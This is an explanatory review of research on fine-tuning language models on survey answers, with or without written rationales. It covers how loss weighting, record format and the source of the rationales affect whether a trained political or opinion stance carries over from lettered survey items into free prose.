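# Adding written rationales to opinion fine-tuning data

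## Survey answers, written rationales and transfer

Opinion fine-tuning means further training a language model on examples that take a side on contested questions, so that the model takes that side too. Most of the examples come from surveys, and each of these pairs a multiple-choice question with the answer that a person, party or group chose. Some researchers add a rationale, or written reasons for the answer, to each example. The rationales might lead the model to take the trained side in everything it writes on the issue, or they might only teach it a way of arguing.

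Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and it writes by drawing one token after another. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simplest method, each example consists of a prompt and a target text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make each target token more probable after the text before it. If the target is the letter A, training makes A more probable after that prompt. If the target is a paragraph that gives an opinion and supports it, training makes every token in the paragraph more probable, without distinguishing the opinion from its support.

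A model's stance is the side it takes on an issue, whether by picking an option or in prose. Researchers mostly measure it by forced choice, showing the model an item and instructing it to pick one option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined this practice on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to force a pick. When Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out, three of the four GPT versions they tried never picked an option, and even the most compliant model failed to pick on about a quarter of the propositions. GPT-3.5 also contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions across ten near-identical phrasings of the opening question. The models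 date from 2023, so these rates may not hold for current ones, but a picked option is a narrow sample of what a model will write on an issue. Researchers use forced choice largely because it takes less computation. The experiments in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) took millions of responses, and longer free answers at that scale would have been computationally impractical.

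### Why researchers train opinions into models

One motive for fine-tuning on survey answers is to simulate respondents. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, want models that predict how a group will answer, so that survey designers can pilot a questionnaire, decide which groups to over-sample and try out their analysis before they pay for the full survey. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, gives the example of a Californian who wants to know how the state will vote on a ballot measure without waiting for a poll. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), fine-tuning on the World Values Survey raised accuracy by 8 to 15 percentage points but narrowed the spread of the simulated opinions, because the models moved towards the most common answer for each type of respondent.

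A second motive is to represent voters or parties. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) train one model for each voter, candidate or party. They open with the idea of "digital twins" that vote on people's behalf, but caution against real use while accuracy differs between left and right. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) have a model write each Swiss party's view on an issue, and a second model can condense these views into a balanced overview.

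Other researchers care about the views a model expresses when it hasn't been assigned a role. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) point out in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that subjective questions have no correct answer, so any reply, including a refusal, encodes an opinion that may influence the user. Stammbach and colleagues list three policies for developers: have the model refuse political questions, have it always give a broad overview, or train it to have an openly declared leaning.

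When a model is used to simulate survey respondents, only the option it picks matters, so training on answers alone may be enough. But a political party's model has to argue for the party's positions, and people rarely ask a chat assistant survey questions. For these uses, training has largely failed if the model expresses the intended stance only when picking from a list.

### One survey item as four training records

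*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) uses an item on government help for people in need. Its options are that the government should provide more assistance (A), should provide less (B), or is providing about the right amount (C). The table shows four ways to turn this item into training data when the answer is A, using an argument invented for this example.

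| Format | Prompt | Target text |
|---|---|---|
| Letter only | The item and its options | A |
| Rationale-first | The item and its options | Many families who qualify for help still cannot cover rent and food. Answer: A |
| Answer-first | The item and its options | A. Many families who qualify for help still cannot cover rent and food. |
| Separate examples | (1) The item and its options; (2) a request for a short argument about government assistance | (1) A; (2) Many families who qualify for help still cannot cover rent and food. |

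In bare-answer training, each record gives only the letter of the chosen answer. Suh and colleagues use a variant in which the target is the distribution of answers in a group, so if 54% of the group chose A, training pushes the model's probability for A towards 0.54.

Order matters in the two combined formats because a model writes from left to right. In a rationale-first record the letter comes after the reasons, so training teaches the model to choose a letter based on the argument it has just written. Zhang and colleagues and Berdoz and colleagues both use this format. In an answer-first record the model chooses the letter from the question alone, then writes a justification that can no longer affect the choice. With separate examples, no single record ties the letter to the argument. If a model trained on arguments for more assistance then picks A more often, the connection must come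 from associations it had already learned between arguments and sides.

The prompt may also specify whose answer the model should give. Zhang and colleagues name a group in the prompt, such as liberals or conservatives, and count the group's most common answer as correct. A model trained on such records learns which answers liberals and conservatives pick, but doesn't necessarily acquire its own stance on assistance. If the prompt names no group, the same answers train the model's default answer.

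### Four steps of transfer

Transfer is the appearance of a trained stance in questions or formats that the training did not contain. It has four steps, at a growing distance from a lettered survey item:

1. *Unseen questions.* The format stays as in training and the question is new. A model trained on assistance to the poor gets a lettered item on, say, public health spending.
2. *Another closed format.* The issue stays and the answer format changes. The model has to agree or disagree with the statement that benefits for poor families are too low, or place itself on a seven-point scale.
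3. *A short free answer.* The model gets the question without any options and replies in a sentence or two.
4. *An essay.* The model writes at length on the issue, for instance an opinion piece on welfare policy.

The first step has the best evidence. Suh and colleagues trained on 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's survey panel, and tested on other panel questions and 133 items from a different institution's survey. Fine-tuning cut the gap between the model's answer shares and the human ones by 32 to 46% compared with the best baselines. They measured this gap by how far the shares would have to shift along the answer scale to match. Jo used a much smaller model and reduced a similar distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions held out of training.

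Success there is weak evidence of success at the second step, given how easily rewording changed the answers picked by the models in Röttger and colleagues' study. The third step needs a judge to assign each free-text answer to a side before the answers can be counted. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), models answer survey questions in interview style without seeing the options, and another language model assigns each reply to an option. Its agreement with a human expert reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That should be enough for comparing averages over many replies, but any single verdict remains uncertain.

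Essays are even harder to score, because an essay can argue both sides and lean only slightly. Röttger and colleagues closely read 100 responses that picked no option, and found that 63% gave arguments for both sides and 22% for one. Training on answers alone may also leave a model's prose unchanged. Jo saw "no discernible difference" in free-form answers after training on answer letters.

The order of the steps depends on what a model was trained on. A model trained only on arguments has practiced writing prose but not choosing lettered answers, so an essay is closer to its training than a survey item is.

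### Two hypotheses about rationales

The first hypothesis is that rationales help the model carry a stance from survey answers into prose. An answer letter does not show why someone chose it, and people can choose the same letter for very different reasons. One voter may want more assistance out of concern for children and another because poverty breeds crime. A rationale states the reason in prose, which the model can reuse in its own writing. If this is right, a model trained on answers with rationales should take the trained side in short free answers and essays more often than a model trained on the same answers alone. The side it takes should also depend on the data, so training on reasons for less assistance should produce essays in favour of less.

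Under the rival hypothesis, rationales teach the model to write confident paragraphs of reasons in the style of the examples, but its choices stay about the same as they would have been without the rationales. Its essays may become longer and more argumentative without consistently leaning towards the trained side.

Training can change a model's answer without changing the theme of its argument, which is the reverse of the second hypothesis. Berdoz and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it agreed that it is not really a big problem that some people have more of a chance in life than others. The untrained model disagreed, saying that everyone deserves an equal shot. After training on the answers of one right-leaning American, it agreed, but still wrote about making sure that everyone has opportunities to improve themselves. This is one selected example and doesn't show how often this happens,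 but an appeal to opportunity evidently fits either answer.

Both hypotheses could hold for the same model, since rationales could shift its prose on the trained issues but only its style on other issues. To tell the hypotheses apart, a study needs to measure both the survey answers a model picks and the side it takes in free writing, and to compare that model with one trained on answers alone. Many studies report only the survey answers. Zhang and colleagues and Berdoz and colleagues both score the chosen option on held-out items, so their main results cover unseen questions but not essays.

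### The datasets and their reasons

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, which contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American Trends Panel polls, with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. Asked what priority the federal government should give to more spending on education, 53.8% of respondents chose "a top priority" and 3.9% chose "should not be done". The dataset does not include respondents' reasons for their answers. Santurkar and colleagues present it as a probe of model behaviour and warn against optimising for it indiscriminately, which is in some tension with fine-tuning on survey answers.

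*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) collects 31,000 short descriptions of situations, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, and attaches 218,000 values, rights and duties to them. Each value, right or duty has a label (it supports the act, opposes it, or could go either way) and a sentence of explanation. In the example, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. Sorensen and colleagues report that only the situations came from people. GPT-4 produced the values, labels and explanations, and human raters then checked a tenth of the data, where all three raters approved 91% of the entries. Zhang and colleagues describe the explanations as human-written and compare them with synthetic rationales, meaning rationales that a model wrote, so they are comparing two sets of machine-written reasons. The task also differs from an opinion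 survey, since a model can say correctly that honesty counts against a lie without taking a side on whether to tell it.

Voting advice tools, which match voters with parties or candidates, provide rationales written by people. The German Wahl-O-Mat, run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), presents 38 theses to which users and parties respond with agree, neutral or disagree. The parties alone supply their answers and justifications, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 geht online* (2025). The justifications were added in 2009, and parties can accept or reject the same thesis for very different reasons, according to bpb's *Die Geschichte des Wahl-O-Mat*. Berdoz and colleagues use six parties' positions from elections between 2021 and 2025, which gives 646 to 760 training questions per party.

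Smartvote does the same in Switzerland with candidates for parliament, who fill in a questionnaire of 30 or 75 questions and may add comments explaining their stance. Stammbach and colleagues gathered about 100,000 of these comments on some 200 questions from three national elections. They trained a model on the comments without the survey answers, asking it for the opinion of a given party in a given language. Comments are optional, so the reasons come only from candidates who chose to give them. Both candidates and parties also write with voters in mind.

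Most surveys don't record reasons, so researchers who want rationales have a model write them. For OpinionQA, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Mini reason its way to a group's most common answer. They kept the text when the answer was right. When it was wrong, they told the model the correct option and asked for an explanation that states the conclusion only at the end. Such an explanation reads as if the model had reasoned its way to the answer, although it was given the answer beforehand. At 100 to 200 tokens, it also counts for far more in training than the single-letter answer. They also asked the model to explain why the option is the most popular one in the group, which is a different task from arguing for it. For smartvote and an American election survey, Berdoz and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B for three to five concise arguments for or against each issue, in the role of a Swiss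 politician or an American voter. Their smartvote training set therefore pairs real candidates' answers with arguments that those candidates didn't make.

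## What a rationale adds to the training signal

Supervised fine-tuning computes a loss for each token in a record. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. Training lowers the sum or average of these losses. A one-letter answer and a 120-token argument both contribute to this total, and what the model can learn from each depends on its position in the record.

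### The loss in each format

Let $q$ be a survey item with its options, $a$ the answer letter and $r$ the rationale. When the letter comes straight after the question, the model makes a direct choice, picking $a$ with probability $p(a \mid q)$. Since the model predicts each token from the text before it, the loss on a record splits into a term for the answer and a term for the rationale.

| Format | Loss |
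|---|---|
| Letter only | $-\log p(a \mid q)$ |
| Rationale-first | $-\log p(r \mid q) - \log p(a \mid q, r)$ |
| Answer-first | $-\log p(a \mid q) - \log p(r \mid q, a)$ |
| Separate examples | $-\log p(a \mid q) - \lambda \log p(r \mid q')$ |

In the last row, $q'$ is a request for an argument on the same issue, and λ is the weight given to the argument.

A model's picks on a lettered test depend on $p(a \mid q)$. Its essays depend on something closer to $p(r \mid q)$, the probability of an argument when no letter comes before it. Rationale-first training includes $p(r \mid q)$ but not $p(a \mid q)$. Answer-first training includes $p(a \mid q)$, but it trains only arguments that follow a letter. Training on answers and rationales as separate examples covers both terms. Because all the terms share one set of parameters, training on any of them usually moves the others too, though the loss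 doesn't require it.

Answer-first training adds a rationale term to the bare-answer loss, and the total can fall a long way without changing the model's direct choice. The added term, $-\log p(r \mid q, a)$, measures how well the model predicts the rationale given the answer. A model can lower it by learning to argue for whichever answer comes first. Suppose the model starts with probability 0.5 on the trained answer A and an average loss of 2.0 on each of 120 rationale tokens. The average loss over all 121 tokens is 1.99. If training lowers the loss on the rationale tokens to 1.5 each, the overall average drops by a quarter to 1.49, with the probability of A still at 0.5. Raising that probability to 0.99 would lower the average by only another 0.006.

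Language models can already argue for an answer they are given. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) gave a large Chinese model two near-identical questions about the meaning of the word "lily", falsely labeled as not matching, and asked it to explain the label. The model wrote that both questions ask for the same information, but that a subtle difference in wording could matter in a broader context, and concluded that they did not match. Opinion data may reinforce this skill. If a dataset holds both liberals' and conservatives' answers to the same items, it contains arguments for opposing answers, each placed after the letter of the answer it supports.

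Rationale-first training has a similar weakness inside the rationale. The argument usually gives away the letter that follows, so the letter adds almost nothing to the loss, and nearly all of the loss comes from $p(r \mid q)$. But once an argument has opened with a sentence like "Poor families need more help than they get", its side is settled, and the remaining tokens only train the model to continue in the same direction. A model can get better at continuing openings on either side without becoming more likely to start on the trained side. If both sides looked equally likely at the start, choosing between them adds 0.69 to the loss, the same as for a letter, while the other hundred or so tokens add far more in total.

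How early a rationale reveals its side depends partly on how researchers produce it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that telling the writing model the answer in advance, with everything else equal, lowered the score of the model trained on its solutions by 16.2 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Most of the harm came from solutions that stated the known answer early instead of deriving it, and instructing the writing model to derive first recovered about two-thirds of the loss. The size of this penalty may not carry over to opinions, which don't follow from steps in the way that sums do, but the tendency to state a known answer early probably does. Zhang and colleagues worked against that tendency when they told GPT-4.1 Mini to keep its conclusion for the end.

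### How much one letter counts

Most training code averages the loss over all target tokens. With a 120-token rationale and a one-token answer letter, the letter has a weight of 1/121, or about 0.8%, compared with 1 in bare-answer training. The letter's effect on training can differ from that fraction, because a token the model gets badly wrong produces a larger correction than one it nearly had right. With enough passes over the data, a model may learn the letter anyway. But the small weight slows that learning, while corrections for the 120 rationale tokens change the same parameters in other directions. Developers who stop training when the average loss levels off could easily stop before the model has learned the letter.

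The hallucination detector in *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) was trained on targets that began with a one-token verdict and continued with about 150 tokens of financial analysis, so the verdict had less than 0.7% of the weight in the loss. The detector soon reached a low loss on validation data, but its accuracy on pairs of contrasting cases was close to random. It gave the most common verdict, followed by fluent, generic analysis. The remedy was to give the verdict token much more weight. The verdict's small weight may not fully explain the failure, because unbalanced verdicts push a model towards the most common one in any format.

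Another remedy is to compute separate losses for the rationale and the label. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a safety filter that writes a case for "safe" and a case for "unsafe" before giving its label. Training uses separate loss terms for the reasoning, the label, the explanation and the fixed formatting, so that the long reasoning doesn't outweigh the label.

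The idea goes back at least to *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), in which Hsieh, Li and colleagues trained small models on the output of a much larger one, a method called distillation. They turned each question into two tasks, using the prefix "label" for the answer alone and "rationale" for the reasons alone. The loss was $L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{rationale}}$. If each part is an average over its own tokens and λ is 1, a one-letter answer counts as much as the whole rationale. In answer-first training, the model can use the answer letter to help predict the argument. Here the rationale task doesn't include the letter, so the model can lower the rationale loss only by predicting the argument from the question.

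Hsieh and colleagues compared the two-task loss with a single target that put the rationale before the answer, using a model of 220 million parameters on four question sets. The two-task loss was the most accurate on all four. On ANLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, it reached 49.58%, compared with 43.50% for the combined target and 43.58% for plain fine-tuning on answers. On a set of commonsense questions, the figures were 63.29%, 61.37% and 62.19%, in the same order. The combined target did slightly better than plain fine-tuning on the other two sets. These results show that the way researchers combine answers and rationales matters, but they come from a small model from 2023 answering questions that have correct answers, so they don't show how large the effect would be on opinions.

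*Reason2Decide* (2025) points out that Hsieh's loss, which treats answers and explanations as separate tasks, has no term that makes them agree. A model could learn to pick A but, when asked for an argument, still give the one it would have given before training. With opinion data, both tasks push towards the same side, so a model that learns both well should give answers and explanations that agree. If it learns only one well, the loss does not penalize the mismatch.

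### Does the rationale improve the answer?

The derivation shows that answer-first training can leave the direct choice unchanged, but several experiments show that the choice often changes. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small models on three sets of commonsense questions, with no rationale, with the rationale before the answer and with the rationale after it. In all nine combinations of model and question set, the rationale after the answer did best and no rationale did worst, with a gap of 4 to 16 points between them. Since the answer came first, the rationale can't have helped at test time, so training on it must have changed $p(a \mid q)$ through the shared parameters. Shuffling the words of the rationales barely reduced the gain, so it did not depend on coherent reasoning.

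*Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports the same ranking for a model that answers questions about video clips. Putting the rationale before the answer made the model worse and biased it towards the last option. Putting a rationale of one or two sentences after the answer improved the model substantially.

Shi and colleagues got the opposite result on language-understanding tasks. They assembled 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 kinds of task, gave a large model the correct labels and had it write 252,507 rationales. They trained Qwen1.5 models of four sizes and tested them on five of the tasks, including reading comprehension, sorting texts by topic and detecting an author's stance. The table gives average scores across the five. In testing, models trained rationale-first wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the others answered directly.

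| Model size (parameters) | Answer only | Rationale-first | Answer-first | Separate examples, one shared average | Separate examples, separate averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 73.39 | 61.25 | 68.09 | 70.47 | 77.03 |
| 1.8 billion | 80.55 | 67.95 | 75.44 | 77.96 | 83.49 |
| 7 billion | 88.51 | 80.02 | 84.42 | 86.98 | 88.81 |
| 32 billion | 91.38 | 87.03 | 89.88 | 90.99 | 91.78 |

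Only one method beat answer-only training at every size. It puts the letter example and the rationale example for the same question in one batch, averages the loss over the letters and over the rationale tokens separately, and adds the two averages. This is Hsieh's loss with λ set to 1. The method with one shared average mixes the same kinds of example, but the long rationales dominate the loss, and on average it did worse than answer-only training at every size. Shi and colleagues conclude that rationales contain useful information, but that a model can use it only if the training preserves what the model learns from the labels.

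The benefit shrinks quickly with size, from 3.6 points for the smallest model to 0.3 and 0.4 for the two largest, so a developer fine-tuning a large model on familiar questions would gain little. The gains were larger when Shi and colleagues trained on every kind of task except the one they tested. On stance detection, for example, the 1.8-billion-parameter model scored 74.3 with rationales and 67.8 without, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.4 and 87.0. These scores come from single runs and measure labels rather than prose, but they bear on transfer because the models had not practised that kind of question.

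The conflict with Wadhwa and colleagues' results probably comes from the tasks. Commonsense questions require the model to bring in facts, and a rationale states those facts. For a language-understanding question, the evidence is already in the text, so the model mainly has to learn which parts of it decide the label. A survey item doesn't closely resemble either, because it has no text to analyse and the correct answer depends on whose opinion the model is learning. Bringing in considerations that the item doesn't mention is a large part of having an opinion on it. That is a reason to expect some benefit from rationales, but the question-answering experiments don't show how much.

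### Choosing after reasoning and choosing directly

A model that has learned to reason before it answers has two ways to reach a letter, and they can lead to different places. If it writes a rationale first, the probability that it ends on answer $a$ is

$$p_{\text{reasoned}}(a \mid q) = \sum_r p(a \mid q, r)\, p(r \mid q),$$

which adds up, over all the rationales it might write, the chance of writing each one times the chance of picking $a$ after it. In *Position* (2026), a paper about business uses of language models, the same formula describes tasks in which the answer runs through a rationale. For a person who reasons carefully, the formula may describe every answer. For a language model it describes only the answers that the model reaches by writing reasons first. When the prompt calls for a letter straight away, the model uses $p(a \mid q)$, and nothing forces the two numbers to match.

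On an item with the options "support" and "oppose", a model might write supporting reasons 80% of the time after rationale-first training and answer in line with its reasons 95% of the time. It would then pick "support" in 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77% of its answers. If the untrained model chose "support" half the time when asked for only the option letter, the trained model may still do so. A researcher would then report a shift of 27 points if the model reasons before answering, but no shift if it gives only the letter.

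The 77% could also arise without any change in what the model argues. Suppose the untrained model already wrote supporting reasons 80% of the time but followed them with a matching letter only 60% of the time. It would then have answered "support" 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 56% of the time. Training that only taught it to answer in line with its own reasons could raise that share to 77%, a gain of 21 points in the survey answers, while its essays argued for the same side as before. To tell which happened, a study has to record the side each rationale takes, the letter that follows it and the letter the model gives without reasoning.

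*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) measures the gap between the direct and the reasoned choice on four-option medical questions. The test cuts off the model's written reasoning after each step, appends "The answer is (" and reads the probability of each letter. Cutting it off before the first step gives the direct choice. Before the model was distilled on another model's reasoning, it put an average probability of 0.75 on its eventual answer before writing any reasoning. After distillation, this fell to 0.64, and the lowest probability during the reasoning fell from 0.69 to 0.49 on average. The distilled model's answers depended more on the reasoning, so its letter-only answers predicted its final answers less well. The same test would work unchanged on survey items.

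In one experiment, Shi and colleagues varied the weight on the letter examples, and at a weight of zero the model trained only on rationale-first records. This training improved direct answers on stance detection, but much less than answers given after reasoning. The 7-billion model's score rose from 71.5 to 80.3 when it answered directly and from 71.2 to 89.3 when it reasoned first. Training on labels alone brought its direct score to 94.4. The two smaller models with reported figures showed the same pattern, gaining 10 to 14 points on direct answers and 32 to 36 on reasoned ones.

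On the task with the longest rationales, the 7-billion-parameter model's direct score fell from 67.3 to 22.4, far below the untrained model's. Some of the drop is surely due to format, since Shi and colleagues note that models trained rationale-first may not produce a bare answer when asked for one. The best results mostly came from equal weights on letters and rationales. A weight of 0 scored worst at every model size, although the paper's discussion describes weights of 0 and 0.25 as generally better than 0.75 and 1.

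When a model writes its rationale before its answer, the answer depends on the rationale, for better or worse. *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (2024) argues that a model trained on rationale-first records will take its answer from the rationale rather than the question, so a minor error or an irrelevant remark can change the answer. Shi and colleagues found cases of this in a 7-billion-parameter model that answered correctly when it chose directly. In one case, the model had to judge whether the writer of a short post supported a ban on motorcycles and electric cycles. The post read "Support, was hit by an electric cycle on the sidewalk". The writer evidently supports the ban, but the model took "support" as approval of cycles on the sidewalk, reasoned consistently from there and concluded that the writer was against the ban. Annotators sorted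 errors of this kind from two tasks and found more misunderstandings of the text than mistakes in logic.

The answer to an opinion item also depends on the reasoning written before it, even though no answer is correct. The first consideration the model happens to write down can determine which letter it chooses. When a question has good arguments on both sides, the letters may therefore vary more from sample to sample than they would if the model chose directly, even if the average is unchanged.

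### One choice, many reasons

Besides giving the model more text to predict, a rationale may contain information that the answer letter lacks, such as whether a voter wants more assistance to help children or to reduce crime.

The identification argument for rationales is that many explanations can fit a choice, and a stated reason rules some of them out. Suppose people who want more government assistance are equally likely to be motivated by worry about children or worry about crime. Both groups choose answer A, so seeing that answer leaves the odds between the two motives even. A new item asks whether to move money from child benefits to policing. A voter who worries about children would oppose this, and one who worries about crime might well support it, so the old answer doesn't help predict the new one. Now suppose the voter adds "No child should go hungry", a sentence that nine in ten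 people with the first motive would write and one in ten with the second. The odds become nine to one that the voter worries about children, and the new answer is fairly easy to predict.

A model given only choices must rely on the kinds of explanation that its earlier training made more likely. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which kinds these are. Language models saw a series of choices by one user between two AI systems, in which the chosen system always had the same moral value and the same superficial feature. For example, the user might always pick a system that avoids harm and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and behaves the same for everyone. The test question then swapped the features, and the model had to predict whether the user would prefer a harm-avoiding system that behaves the same for everyone or an error-correcting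 system that adapts. The model would predict the first if it had inferred that the user cares about avoiding harm, and the second if it had inferred that the user likes adaptive systems.

Across nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, predictions followed the value in only 30% of about 105,000 answers. Every model scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. Showing the models 40 examples instead of a handful made almost no difference, as expected from the identification argument, because each added example fits both explanations equally well. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same developer.

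The examples deliberately give no reason to prefer the value over the feature, so the 30% measures a tendency, not an error rate. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting by the value isn't always reasonable. They also didn't give people the same task. When they told participants which value a user preferred, 91% of the predictions matched it, but this shows only that people can recognise a value when they know what to look for. Language models also did well when given the value. They had difficulty inferring it from the choices, and a stated reason would save them that step. The models in the study are from 2024 and 2025, and they learned from examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning.

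Asking the models to reason first lowered the rate from 30% to 25%, and Ashkinaze and colleagues noticed that the written reasoning often mentioned the superficial features. An explicit instruction to go by the deeper value raised the rate to 33%, still well below chance. A model that writes a synthetic rationale for someone else's choice has to guess the motive, and in this study the models' guesses tended to favour superficial features. Training on a wrong guess would steer the next model towards the wrong explanation more strongly than training on the answer letter alone.

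Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested whether people's own reasons improve predictions. They fitted a simple model of one person's preferences rather than fine-tuning a language model. This preference model scores each option by a weighted sum of its features and predicts that the person will tend to pick the option with the higher score. The features were 4,096 numbers that a language model produced from each text. Each participant made only 20 choices between two options, so a vast number of different weightings would fit the choices equally well. They give the example of a student who prefers Brown University to Penn State, presumably for its small classes and not for its place in the alphabet. A standard preference model has no built-in information that class size is the more likely reason.

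Their remedy has two parts. First, a language model wrote reasons for picking either side of many pairs of options and condensed these into ten named dimensions, such as privacy and social harmony for moral dilemmas or emotional depth and humour for films. The preference model could use only these ten dimensions. Second, after each choice, some participants saw statements about what they seemed to care about, based on that choice, and corrected them. One group could keep or delete each statement, and another could move it along a five-step scale. Participants therefore edited prepared sentences rather than writing rationales in their own words.

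In two pre-registered experiments with about 450 people each, one on dilemmas and one on films, restricting the model to the ten named dimensions raised accuracy on unseen choices by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with ten random directions, a weak baseline. Compared with the ten directions along which the options vary most, the named dimensions did better on dilemmas and about as well on films. Feedback added less, and did so less reliably. Beyond the gain from the named dimensions, keeping or deleting statements added 4.5 points on dilemmas and nothing on films (an estimate of −0.7). The five-step scale added 2.3 and 2.6 points. Wojtowicz and colleagues chose how heavily to weight the feedback after the experiments, by cross-validation on participants other than those they scored.

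The extra accuracy was largest when the model had seen only a few choices, and it shrank as the model saw more. If that carries over to language models, rationales should help most when there are few answers. A smartvote candidate fills in a single questionnaire, so a comment could add a good deal of information about what the candidate wants. OpinionQA has a large demographic group's answers to many more questions, and those answers may already narrow down the group's motives fairly well.

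Participants preferred the summaries built with their feedback in every condition, including the one on films, where the feedback did not improve predictions. So a plausible account of someone's reasons can satisfy that person without helping a model predict their next choice. Readers who rate how well a model's essays express a party's views could also mistake a plausible account for one that improves predictions.

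To add information about motive, a rationale also has to come from whoever made the choice. A rationale that a model writes from only the question and the chosen letter contains no further information about the respondent's motive, only the model's idea of a typical one. Such a rationale may still help the trained model write about the issue, since it supplies vocabulary and arguments for the trained side, and it may even help on new items if most respondents do share the typical motive. But only a text such as a party's justification in the Wahl-O-Mat or a candidate's comment on smartvote can show which of several possible reasons the party or candidate had, or at least which one they chose to give voters.

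## What training on bare answers does to free writing

Rationales can close a gap between a model's picks and its prose only if training on bare answers changes the picks more, and few researchers have checked whether it does. Jo's experiment comes closest to a direct test. It found no difference in free-form answers, but it could have detected only a large one.

### Survey letters and eight open prompts

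Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B on 70% of the questions in OpinionQA, using the distribution of human answers to each question as the target, as Suh and colleagues did. Fine-tuning reduced the average distance between the model's answer shares and the human ones from 0.22 to 0.13 on the test questions and 0.12 on the training questions, so memorising individual questions explains little of the gain.

Lower confidence explains more of the improvement. Jo also tried temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities without changing how it ranks the options. A single scaling factor for all questions, with no fine-tuning, reduced the distance from 0.22 to 0.17, about half of the improvement. A model that now gives one answer 60% of the time instead of 95% matches a divided public better but still favours the same side, so this kind of change adds little that could show up in its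 essays.

The same doubt applies to Jo's test across topics. Jo collected further panel surveys from 2016 to 2020, sorted the questions into eight topics, trained a model on each topic and tested it on the others. All but one of the combinations improved. The largest gains were on trust in institutions after training on COVID or politics, and on topics such as online dating and social media after training on questions about AI and technology companies. Jo infers that transfer depends on how closely two topics are related, which fits the differences between combinations. But Jo compared the trained models with the untrained model, not with a temperature-scaled one, so a general loss of confidence could account for some of the improvement in every case.

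Jo tested free writing by giving the model eight open prompts before and after training and sampling 100 replies to each. Only two of the prompts concern policy, one on the death penalty and one on universal healthcare. The others are a greeting, questions about a favourite colour, the scientific method and the capital of France, and requests for a short story and a joke. Jo read the replies and found no general trends that separated the two models, and thought this unsurprising after training on answer letters alone.

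No one counted how many replies took each side, and a modest shift would be hard to detect even with a count. If the untrained model supported universal healthcare in 50 out of 100 replies, the trained model would have to support it in about 64 before the difference could be distinguished from sampling noise. The training target also makes a change hard to notice. On an issue that divides Americans, a model that carried its training perfectly into prose would argue for each side some of the time, and a reader could easily mistake that for the mixture of replies the model gave before training. Jo's result is therefore weak evidence about models trained to take one side. Jo also didn't train a model on rationales, so the experiment can't show whether rationales would have worked better.

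Letter training did have effects outside the survey. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the trained model was less sure of its answers and picked the correct letter less often in almost all of the 15 subjects that Jo plotted. Jo trained another copy on answers in words, taken from the game show *Family Feud*, whose questions come with replies from 100 people. This copy wrote shorter replies to the open prompts. It cut off about a third of its stories early and told the set-up of a joke without the punchline, probably because the short training answers had taught it to stop. Rationales contain many more words, so they will presumably change how a model writes, whether or not they change the side it takes.

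### Partisan feedback and issues left out of training

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained models towards one party's answers instead of the national average. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. For each of the 500 OpinionQA questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans, the untrained model wrote eight replies, each of which had to begin with its chosen option. Simulated users then preferred whichever reply chose the option most popular in their party. One copy of the model learned from a 90% Democratic audience and another from a 90% Republican audience.

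Replies could run to 60 tokens, enough for a sentence or two of explanation, so this isn't strictly bare-answer training. But the preferences depended only on the selected option, not on any reasons given.

On 160 unseen questions with large gaps between the parties, the two copies picked different options 41% of the time for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B, averaged over five runs. Some of this disagreement could be chance, but the main experiment couldn't measure how much because it had no pair of copies trained on the same audience. A smaller experiment gives a rough estimate. Two copies of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model disagreed on 3.8% of questions when they were trained on separate draws of the whole population's answers, and on 31.9% when each was trained on its own partisan audience.

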